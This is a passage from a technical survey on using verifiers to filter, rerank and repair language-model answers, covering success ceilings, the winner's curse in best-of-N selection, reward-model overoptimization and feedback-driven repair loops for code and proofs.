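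Training with CURE on 4,500 problems raised the accuracy of 7- and 14-billion-parameter models by 5.3% when they wrote a single program and by 9.0% when the best of several was chosen. This kind of training may matter more than model size. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, which also trains a test writer and a program writer against each other. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with UTRL outperformed GPT-4.1 at writing tests.

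However, CURE's labels are only as accurate as its trusted tests. If those tests miss a bug, CURE labels the faulty program correct, and a new test loses its reward because it exposes the bug.

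## Filtering and reranking sampled answers

Developers can use a verifier to choose among several sampled answers to the same task, without changing the generator. Filtering here means submitting a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Reranking always submits the top-scoring answer, however low its score. As the number of samples grows, the success rate of filtering rises and then levels off, while that of reranking can rise and then fall.

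### The ceiling on filtering

Suppose a generator answers a task correctly with probability $p$, and its samples are independent. With true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, a single sample is correct and accepted with probability $tp$, and wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The verifier therefore accepts a sample with probability

$$s = tp + f(1-p)$$

and rejects all $N$ samples with probability $(1-s)^N$. If at least one passes, a randomly chosen accepted answer is correct with probability $tp/s$, which is the verifier's precision. The success rate is the product of the two:

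$$\text{success} = \bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)\,\frac{tp}{s}$$

$N$ appears only in the first factor, so drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one answer passes but does not improve the quality of the answers that pass. The table applies the formula to the verifier with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ and the two generators from the earlier example.

| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Success, p = 0.02 |
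|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

After 16 samples, the better generator has almost certainly produced at least one correct answer, but the system still submits a wrong one about 30% of the time. The weaker generator levels off at 0.16.

With one sample, filtering lowers the success rate from 0.20 to 0.18, because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other answer to submit. The loss can be larger in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed public data in which a language model scored a coding agent's patches. A single attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Submitting that attempt only if its score passed 0.5 cut the figure to 25.1%.

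Stroebl and colleagues had described the ceiling in 2024 for verifiers that never reject a correct answer. They concluded that a weak model can never match a strong one by resampling if the strong model's accuracy on one attempt exceeds the precision of the weak model's accepted answers. In the example, any model that is right 70% of the time beats the $p=0.2$ generator, however many answers the generator samples. On HumanEval, several models fell short of GPT-4o in this way, mostly because of a minority of tasks with poor tests.

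Accepting wrong answers usually matters more than rejecting correct ones. If $f=0$, the ceiling is 1 for any positive $t$, and a low $t$ only means the system needs more samples. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found the same asymmetry when dividing a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. The $(k+1)$th attempt at a task helps only if the first $k$ fail and it succeeds, which has probability $p(1-p)^k$. This is highest at $p=1/(k+1)$, so extra attempts help most on tasks of medium difficulty and little on hopeless ones. Using a related model's past results to identify solvable tasks raised the share solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain persisted when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but nearly vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. At $p=0.02$, even a verifier with $t=1$ has a precision of only 0.29 if $f=0.05$.

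### When a wrong answer has a cost

Stroebl and colleagues are also known for curves that bend downward as the number of attempts grows. The ceiling cannot produce that shape, since the success formula never falls as $N$ rises. Their curves bend only when a wrong answer costs something. They gave a correct answer a value of 1, no answer a value of 0, and a wrong answer a cost $c$ of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. (Their remark that the best number of attempts is finite "even at zero computational cost" concerns the price of sampling. It does not mean that wrong answers are free.)

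For a single kind of task, the expected reward is

$$\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)\,\frac{tp-c\,f(1-p)}{s}$$

which also moves in only one direction as $N$ grows, upward if the fraction is positive and downward if it is negative. A bend requires a mixture of tasks. Suppose that $p$ is 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.02 on the rest, with the same verifier as before and $c=1$. The average reward is 0.055 with one sample, peaks at 0.154 with eight, and then declines toward 0.116. By the eighth sample, most of the easier tasks already have an accepted answer. Later samples mainly produce acceptances on the hard tasks, where 84% of accepted answers are wrong.

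HumanEval has this kind of mixture, with many easy tasks, some very hard ones and few in between. At a cost of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. At high enough costs it was zero, meaning the system did best by not answering. The decline was much more gradual for some model families than for others, and the researchers could not explain why. The appropriate cost also depends on the application, since a subtle bug may be tolerable in a throwaway script but very harmful in security software.

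### Mixing generators and adding judges

The filtering formula assumes one generator and one value of $p$, and averaging it over tasks with different values of $p$ can give a considerably different result. On Iyengar's sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

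Iyengar also derived an exact formula for several generators, where generator $m$ supplies $n_m$ samples. Let $a_m$ be the probability that one of its samples is both correct and accepted, and $s_m$ the probability that it is accepted. The success rate is

$$\int_0^1 \Bigl(\prod_{l}(1-s_l u)^{n_l}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_m \frac{n_m\,a_m}{1-s_m u}\Bigr)\,du$$

The formula can be derived by giving every sample a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and submitting the first accepted sample to arrive, which is equivalent to picking an accepted sample at random. A sample that arrives at time $u$ is submitted if it passes and no accepted sample arrived before it. A sample from generator $l$ arrives before $u$ and passes with probability $s_l u$, so the product is the probability that no sample does both. Dividing by $1-s_m u$ removes the submitted sample's own factor, leaving the probability that no other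 sample does both. Integrating over $u$ gives the formula, which reduces to the earlier one when there is a single generator.

Adding a second generator helps if it is good at the tasks the first one fails, but generators often fail on the same tasks. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures were independent.

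Taking a majority vote over more judge calls has a similar limitation. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ judge calls accepts. The ceiling on filtering depends on the ratio $F_k/T_k$, so extra calls lower the ceiling if they increase $F_k$ by a larger factor than $T_k$. Iyengar tested this with eight language model judges. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. This raised the ratio slightly, and the measured success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points at 64 samples. A majority vote averages out the judges' random errors but not the errors they share, and a third of the wrong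 MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

The verifier's error rates also depend on which model generated the answers. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's, and across 17 models this rate had an almost perfect positive correlation with accuracy. Accepted programs from stronger models are still more often correct, because those models write far fewer wrong programs.

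Verifiers that output a score have an advantage here over unit tests that only pass or fail a program, because developers can move the score threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models (trained models that score answers) passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, 9 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

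These interactions make general rules for allocating a sampling budget unreliable. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, fits the formula to a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task, and picks the combination of generators, samples and judge calls with the highest predicted success. On unseen tasks it came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best combination in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The widest margins slightly overstate SPLIT's advantage. Always using the strongest model, for example, lost about 12 points on MATH, largely because the smallest budgets did not cover even one sample from that model.

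The formula implies that once one answer to a task has passed, more samples cannot raise the chance of submitting a correct one, so the system can stop. In Iyengar's simulations, stopping at the first acceptance saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no drop in the success rate.

### Reranking and the winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the winner's curse to best-of-N. In an auction where bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Similarly, a high score can reflect a good answer, a scoring error in its favour, or both, so picking the top-scoring answer selects for such errors as well as for quality.

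Suppose that a verifier's score is the answer's quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score among 16 answers averages about 2.5, but the quality of the top-scoring answer averages only about 1.25, half its score. Reranking still helps, because the average quality of the chosen answer rises with the number of answers $N$, though more slowly than its score.

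A decline needs something more, namely errors that dominate among the very highest scores. Consider a generator whose answers fall into three kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 0.80 |
| Wrong, ordinary | 79% | 0.30 |
| Wrong, with a feature the verifier overrates | 1% | 0.95 |

If each sample independently has a 20% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being overrated (wrong, but scored above every correct answer), best-of-N returns a correct answer with probability $0.99^N-0.79^N$. This is the chance that the samples include at least one correct answer and no overrated one. A filter on the same scores with a threshold of 0.5 accepts both the correct and the overrated answers, so its chance of returning a correct answer cannot exceed 20/21, however many samples are drawn.

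| Samples | Average top score | Success, reranking | Success, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 14 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

This verifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 98.75% of the time, which is excellent by the usual measure. But 256 samples almost always include a wrong answer that the verifier overrates, and reranking selects it whenever it appears. The score of the selected answer still rises steadily as more samples are drawn, so the score alone doesn't reveal the problem. Filtering treats all accepted answers alike, so it selects overrated answers only in proportion to how common they are.

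Cobbe and colleagues reported this decline in 2021, in the first work on learned verifiers for mathematics. Accuracy on school-level problems improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. More recent reward models show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per problem on GSM8K, the benchmark Cobbe and colleagues introduced. When one reward model was used to choose the answer, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples.

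Reranking can beat filtering. As $N$ grows, reranking's success rate approaches the precision among the very highest scores, while filtering's approaches the average precision above the threshold, and either can be larger. Iyengar compared the two using a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, submitting the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for filtering by judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for filtering with a single judge call.

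### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

The amount of selection in best-of-N depends on $N$ and hardly at all on the verifier, which makes it easy to quantify. Rank all the answers the generator could give by score, and let $u$ be an answer's percentile, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The generator's own answers are spread evenly over $u$. The best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$, because any of the $N$ samples could be the best and the other $N-1$ must fall below it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the answers that best-of-N returns:

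$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\bigl(Nu^{N-1}\bigr)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The 3.2 nats at $N=64$ mean that best-of-N makes the answers it returns, on geometric average, about 24 times more likely than they are under the generator alone. This figure does not measure whether the answers are better.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that this formula, which also appears in OpenAI's 2022 post, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Researchers had long treated it as exact, but its derivation assumes that no two samples tie. If the verifier returns only "accept" or "reject" and the system breaks ties at random, best-of-N can only favour accepted answers. With the earlier verifier, the divergence therefore never exceeds filtering's 1.35 nats, however large $N$ is.

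Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the standard early study of the decline. They treated a large reward model as the oracle, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the small ones. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the oracle's score closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

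for best-of-N, and $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the peak comes at $d=2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 148 samples. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the oracle's score and to start lowering it. These curves are fits to one experimental setup. They describe a typical shape, but do not tell developers where the peak will be for a new verifier.

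### Tuning N and softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues call that point the hacking threshold and find it with an algorithm named HedgeTune. It requires a sample of answers with both the verifier's scores and true scores, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge. The algorithm converts the verifier's scores to percentiles and then solves for the $N$ at which the average true score $r(u)$ stops rising:

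$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

A larger $N$ shifts probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones, so the factor $1+N\log u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/N}$ and positive above it. At the solution, the gains and losses from this shift cancel. In the three-kinds example, the solution is $N=14$, and the factor changes sign at the 93rd percentile.

This search relies on the curve having a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but the theorem is too broad. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 in the example were correct and scored 0.99. Success would then rise, fall, and rise again at very large $N$ as those answers began to be selected. The single-peak claim does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, which is the usual picture when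 a minority of overrated answers gets the highest scores.

Another way to hedge is soft best-of-N, which draws one of the $N$ samples at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot\text{score}}$. $\lambda=0$ ignores the scores, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. In the three-kinds example with many samples, success peaks at about 81% when $\lambda$ is near 8.6. That is slightly below what best-of-14 achieves, but success no longer falls sharply as more samples are drawn. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on how far soft best-of-N moves from the generator.

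Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which samples a random number of answers (one plus a Poisson variable) and returns the one with the highest score. This nearly achieves the ideal trade-off between average score and divergence, which is also the goal of reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. For evenly distributed scores, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average score. Developers can therefore try different strengths of optimisation without training a new model for each.

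In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the verifier's score misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with a tuned $\lambda$ had a 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They then trained small reward models on a larger one's preferences, flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs. Tuning recovered the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but when the small model was wrong from the start, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the verifier. These results depend on the true scores used for tuning, which in the second experiment came from another reward model.

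### Penalising atypical answers

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and the overrated ones are often unusual. Yu and colleagues use this to lower the scores of strange answers. They take the reward model's internal activations at a fixed layer, $T(x,y)$, and train a second, smaller network $P(x,y)$ to predict them on ordinary answers from the generator. The prediction is good for familiar answers and poor for unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a penalty on the reward model's score $\hat r$:

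$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

The second network needs prompts and sampled answers but no correctness labels. The idea reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for visiting states it predicts badly.

Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K problems and tested it on three benchmarks. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, then the accuracy at $N=512$.

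| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination is clearly better than the reward model alone. The paper's table shows its accuracy dropping 1.5 points from the peak, although the text says it improves "monotonically with N". On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone, which favours the most ordinary answer, did best, and adding the reward model lowered accuracy.

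Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer after a set marker. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked the marker, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A short, correct response with the marker rose from 976th place to first. BigBench-Hard contains many multiple-choice tasks, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far below what guessing would achieve. This suggests that many of the responses the reward model ranked first had no answer in the required form. A simple format check might also have removed those responses, but the comparison does not include one.

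Training the second network to predict the reward model's activations gave 81.0% on GSM8K at 512 samples, while predicting those of a randomly initialised network, the usual choice in exploration, gave at most 74.9%. Larger predictors fitted the activations better but selected worse answers, probably because they could also reproduce unfamiliar activations. The method cannot distinguish an unusual wrong answer from an unusual correct one, so it would also penalise original solutions.

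### Whether best-of-N is suboptimal

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N, properly tuned, is as good as any method that uses the same samples and scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in general it is not. The analysis assumes that the verifier's score is close to the true reward on average, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ over the generator's answers. This assumption still allows large errors on rare answers. An answer with probability $3/N$ can have a score that is wrong by as much as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/3}$, and that answer appears among $N$ samples more than 95% of the time. The proof constructs a case of this kind in which best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt N$, a gap that grows with $N$.

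The proposed replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the $\chi^2$-divergence to limit how far the selected answers may depart from the generator. In effect, it weights an answer by how far its score exceeds a cutoff, so a rare answer with a very high score is favoured but not certain to be selected. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that this method is optimal under its assumptions and does not get worse as $N$ grows.

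Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replied in March 2026. (Block is an author of both papers, and of *From Curiosity to Caution*.) They point out that in the earlier experiments a well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated method, on either quality or cost. They explain this by changing what counts as success and as error. People usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers and evaluate language models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer is preferred. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by win rate, and the verifier's error $\varepsilon$ by the share of pairs it orders wrongly, with ties counting half. Up to a constant, best-of-N then falls short of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

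$$N\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)+\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The first term is the loss from selecting on the verifier's errors, and it grows with $N$. The second term is the loss from drawing too few samples to find what $\pi^*$ would return, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator, and $\mathcal E_M$ is the amount by which $\pi^*$'s probabilities exceed $M$ times the generator's, summed over all answers. A matching lower bound shows that, if $N$ is well chosen, no method using the same samples and scores can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

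In the three-kinds example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.012, so $N\varepsilon$ reaches 1 at 84 samples. With that many samples, 57% of the answers that reranking selects are overrated.

The two papers largely agree about answers that are simply right or wrong. In that case win rate and average reward are equivalent, and both papers find that a tuned best-of-$N$ is optimal but fails if $N$ is too large. They disagree about graded quality, as in dialogue or creative writing, where the right measure depends on what the developers care about. Win rate counts a disastrous answer as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly worse one. If disastrous answers are much worse for the developers than mediocre ones, average reward is the better measure and the older result still applies.

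Sriraman and Block also give a simple variant that does not get worse with more samples. The system returns a random answer from the top $1/M$ of the samples instead of the top scorer. In the example with $M=5$ and many samples, the top fifth consists of the overrated 1% and another 19% that are correct, so the success rate is 95%. With $M=100$, the top hundredth contains only overrated answers, so the success rate is zero. The variant removes the need to limit $N$, but developers still have to choose $M$, and a bad choice of $M$ is as harmful as a bad choice of $N$.

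### What the ROC curve predicts

Lowering a scored verifier's threshold makes it accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of both filtering and best-of-N on a given task. For filtering, the ceiling depends on the ratio $t/f$, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point for the chosen threshold. For best-of-N, Iyengar's result for top-score selection can be rewritten as

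$$\text{success}=N\,p\int_0^1\bigl[1-pt-(1-p)f(t)\bigr]^{N-1}dt$$

where $f(t)$ is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts a share $t$ of correct answers. A perfect verifier, with $f(t)=0$, gives the coverage $1-(1-p)^N$. A useless one, with $f(t)=t$, gives $p$ for every $N$.

At small $N$, the whole curve contributes to the integral. At large $N$, the bracket is close to zero except where both rates are tiny, so only the bottom-left corner of the curve matters. Two verifiers that differ only in that corner will look the same in a test with a few samples but may perform very differently with thousands. The three-kinds verifier is an extreme case because its curve stays at zero until $f=0.0125$, which hardly affects the area under the curve but drives best-of-N performance to zero as $N$ grows.

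Dorner and colleagues also analysed rejection sampling, a version of filtering that keeps drawing answers until one passes. *ROC-N-Reroll* reports that rejection sampling beats best-of-N for the same average number of samples, both in theory and in experiments with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Because it stops at the first acceptable answer, it can draw more samples in runs that start badly. In the three-kinds example, it draws about 4.8 samples on average and is right 95% of the time, compared with 64% for best-of-5.

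In Iyengar's data on coding agents, by contrast, submitting the top-scoring patch resolved more issues than filtering at any threshold tested when there were two or more attempts per issue. The conditions were different, though. Both methods had the same fixed number of attempts, so filtering could not sample more patches when none reached the threshold, and the same threshold applied to every issue. The verifier generally gave higher scores on easier issues, so a threshold that suited those was too strict for harder ones. Reranking avoids this problem because it compares only patches for the same issue.

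Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the loss from rejection sampling through Youden's index, $J=t-f$, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a random one. With no limit on how far the output may depart from the generator, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{s}\,J\right)$$

For the verifier with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ and the generator with $p=0.2$, this gives 0.31, which agrees with the ceiling of 0.69. The index $J$ alone is not enough to compare verifiers. A verifier with $t=0.8$ and $f=0$ also has $J=0.8$, but its ceiling is 1 because $s$ is smaller.

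Mukherjee and colleagues mainly study what happens when developers limit how far the system departs from the generator, for instance to keep its style or variety. Always returning an accepted answer makes each accepted answer $1/s$ times as likely as it was under the generator, or 3.8 times in the example. If the limit is a factor of 2 on average, the system has to return a rejected answer about 30% of the time, and it succeeds about 49% of the time. As developers relax the limit, the gap between the system and the best policy allowed under that limit first widens, because the best policy improves faster than a system with an imperfect verifier can. The gap may then narrow if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally levels off. In their experiments, methods that sometimes return a rejected answer did better than best-of-N under tight limits and worse under loose ones.

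## Using a verifier's objections to repair an answer

Filtering and reranking can only return an answer the generator has already written. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026, *LLM-as-an-Improver*) sampled five programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Gemma 4 31B wrote no correct program for 117 problems, and Qwen3-32B wrote none for 215. On those problems, even a perfect verifier could only have picked a wrong program. Repair can still succeed there because the generator writes a new answer.

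### The repair loop

1. The generator drafts an answer.
2. The verifier checks it.
3. If the answer fails, the system turns the result into a message.
4. The generator writes a revision, usually with the task, the failed answer and the message in its prompt.
5. The verifier checks the revision, and the system keeps it or goes back to the earlier version.
6. The loop stops when the verifier accepts an answer or the budget of rounds runs out.

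A repair loop stops the first time the verifier accepts an answer, so if that answer is faulty, the fault remains. Deng, Li and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier called ARBITER to judge solutions to competitive programming problems (*Beyond the Verdict*, 2026). In one training run, 22% of the programs it accepted on harder problems were faulty. Penalising such acceptances in training cut this to 19%, but the verifier then accepted only 63% of correct programs, down from 77%. A repair loop sends each rejected correct program back for a rewrite, which may break it.

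### What the message contains

A verifier's objection can be a bare rejection, the name of the failed check, or a counterexample, which is a specific case where the answer is wrong. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, compared all three on 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given state. A logic solver checked each answer against the machine's safety requirements, and the language model could revise its answer up to five times.

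| Message after a rejected answer | Answers accepted in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 36 of 65 |
| Bare rejection | 38 of 65 |
| Violated requirements | 52 of 65 |
| Violated requirements and a counterexample | 64 of 65 |

The counterexample is unusually informative here because it is a machine state that meets every requirement but contradicts the answer. If the model says the alarm stays off when the requirements demand that it sound, every counterexample shows the alarm on, which is the right answer. The top two rows are also a weak baseline, because the model ran at temperature 0, where it mostly repeats itself when asked again. The solver that supplied the feedback also marked the final answers.

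*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) reports a similar pattern in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. At equal compute, listing the commands allowed at the point of failure worked much better than showing the raw error message. Giving only the location of the failure was not enough. Whether the information came as prose or as a structured record made little difference.

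For harder tasks, a written diagnosis may be as useful as a counterexample. ARBITER returns a verdict, a diagnosis and a small program that generates a failing input. Deng and colleagues used it to guide GPT-OSS-120B through the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, with at most 50 official submissions per problem. The expected score was 385 points, which is above the gold-medal threshold. With feedback from the official judge, which usually gives only a verdict or a score, it was 335. Adding the failing input to the diagnosis did not consistently help further, probably because a failing input shows that an algorithm is wrong but not what the right one would be.

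### Verify-Repair-Reselect

Tomihari and Ichikawa's method, Verify-Repair-Reselect (VRR), combines repair with selection. A language model scores each sampled answer on several necessary conditions, such as whether a program meets the specification, and the system multiplies the scores and picks a winner. Repair starts only if no answer's product reaches 0.5, or if at least three judgements are unresolved. Multiplying makes the threshold strict, since an answer that scores 0.79 on each of three conditions has a product of only 0.49.

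The generator then writes three alternatives:

- a repaired version of the winner;
- a repaired version of the runner-up;
- a new solution that takes a different approach.

For programming tasks, the system discards any alternative that does not compile, fails a public test or duplicates an earlier program. The remaining alternatives then compete with the original winner under the same conditions. VRR keeps the original winner in the comparison because the verifier's objections are estimates that may be wrong, and revising a correct answer to meet a mistaken objection can ruin it. It drops the other original answers to reduce the amount of checking.

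Tomihari and Ichikawa compared VRR with using Kwok and colleagues' averaged scores to choose from the same starting pool, without adding to it. Across two models and eight benchmarks, VRR did better in nine of the 16 combinations, tied in four and did worse in three. The largest gain was 4 points, or about eight questions, on GPQA.

On LiveCodeBench, VRR solved 18 of the 117 problems for which Gemma's pool had no correct program, and 7 of the 215 for which Qwen's pool had none. With Gemma, VRR solved 14 more problems overall than the fixed-pool method. The whole gain came from those 18 problems, because VRR solved four fewer of the problems whose pool contained both correct and wrong programs.

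These comparisons did not control for compute. VRR took less time than the fixed-pool method in every recorded case, for example 109 seconds per problem against 156 on LiveCodeBench with Gemma, but the runs differed in batching and caching. The experiment also did not test the fixed-pool method with three extra fresh samples in its pool, so some of the recoveries may have come from the additional attempts rather than the objections.

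### Choosing which error to fix next

A verifier often reports several errors at once, and fixing one changes which others appear. This happens with Verus, which checks Rust programs against formal specifications. AutoVerus and VeruSAGE, two repair systems built on Verus, use a fixed priority list to choose which error to fix next. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a small learned model that takes the program, the error messages and the earlier choices as input.

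One example is a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Verus reports that the sum may overflow and that it cannot prove the loop invariant, a statement that should hold after every pass. A fixed ranking of errors puts overflow first, and the repair then spends its four remaining rounds on an assertion it never proves. Starting with the invariant leads to a verified program in five rounds. Along that path, Verus reports the same pair of errors, a failed assertion and a possible overflow, at three points. The assertion should be repaired first at two of them and the overflow at the third, so no fixed ranking would choose correctly every time.

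To train the selector, Jiang and colleagues tried every reported error type at each step and recorded which sequences ended well. They tested it by replaying its choices on stored repairs of held-out tasks. The number of verified programs rose from 185 to 194 out of 1,270 cases, with 12 gained and 3 lost.

VeruSteer could not have gained much more. The fixed list failed while some other recorded order succeeded in only 15 of the 1,270 cases, and VeruSteer succeeded in 12 of those. Perfect choices would have given 200 verified programs, because no recorded order worked within five rounds in the other 1,070 cases. The main obstacle was therefore the repairs themselves. The stored data contain only one sampled repair for each choice, so a live run could turn out differently.

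### Repair compared with a fresh start

Feedback can raise the success rate even when revising a failed answer works no better than starting again. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (September 2026), de Curtò and de Zarzà studied a search for mimetic operators, which are matrices that approximate derivatives while preserving properties such as conservation. A language model proposed the structure of each operator as a short program, ordinary software computed the coefficients, and a fixed verifier tested the result.

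The verifier accepted 32 of 240 random proposals and 120 of 240 from a search based on expert knowledge. It accepted 20 of 120 proposals from language models that had no record of earlier proposals, and 66 of 120 when the models could see earlier proposals with their full measurements. The experiment also randomised whether a model was offered the chance to refine a proposal that had just failed. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 refined proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%), so the gain from seeing earlier proposals is not strong evidence for repair.

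With so few proposals, the true difference could be as large as about 20 points in either direction. Still, the failures suggest why refinement might not help. Of 638 proposals for which no coefficients existed and the software could identify the conflict, 637 broke a condition that links the whole operator. Changing one part rarely fixes such a violation. The measurements seem to have helped by steering the models toward better kinds of structure, but this is uncertain because the feedback conditions also differed in their schedules of models and roles.

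In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) separated the effects of the parts of a repair prompt more cleanly, using Lean proofs. They took one failed proof per problem, varied what the next prompt contained, and sampled four new attempts for each version. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Contents of the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
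|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
| The same, with a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

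Showing a model its own failed proof did the most harm. Qwen copied that proof outright in 17% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%, while a failed proof of another theorem caused almost no loss. The correct error message helped Qwen recover, and the comparison with another problem's message shows that its content mattered. Most of this recovery came on proofs written in an obsolete version of Lean's syntax, which the message identifies and the model can easily fix. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the message.

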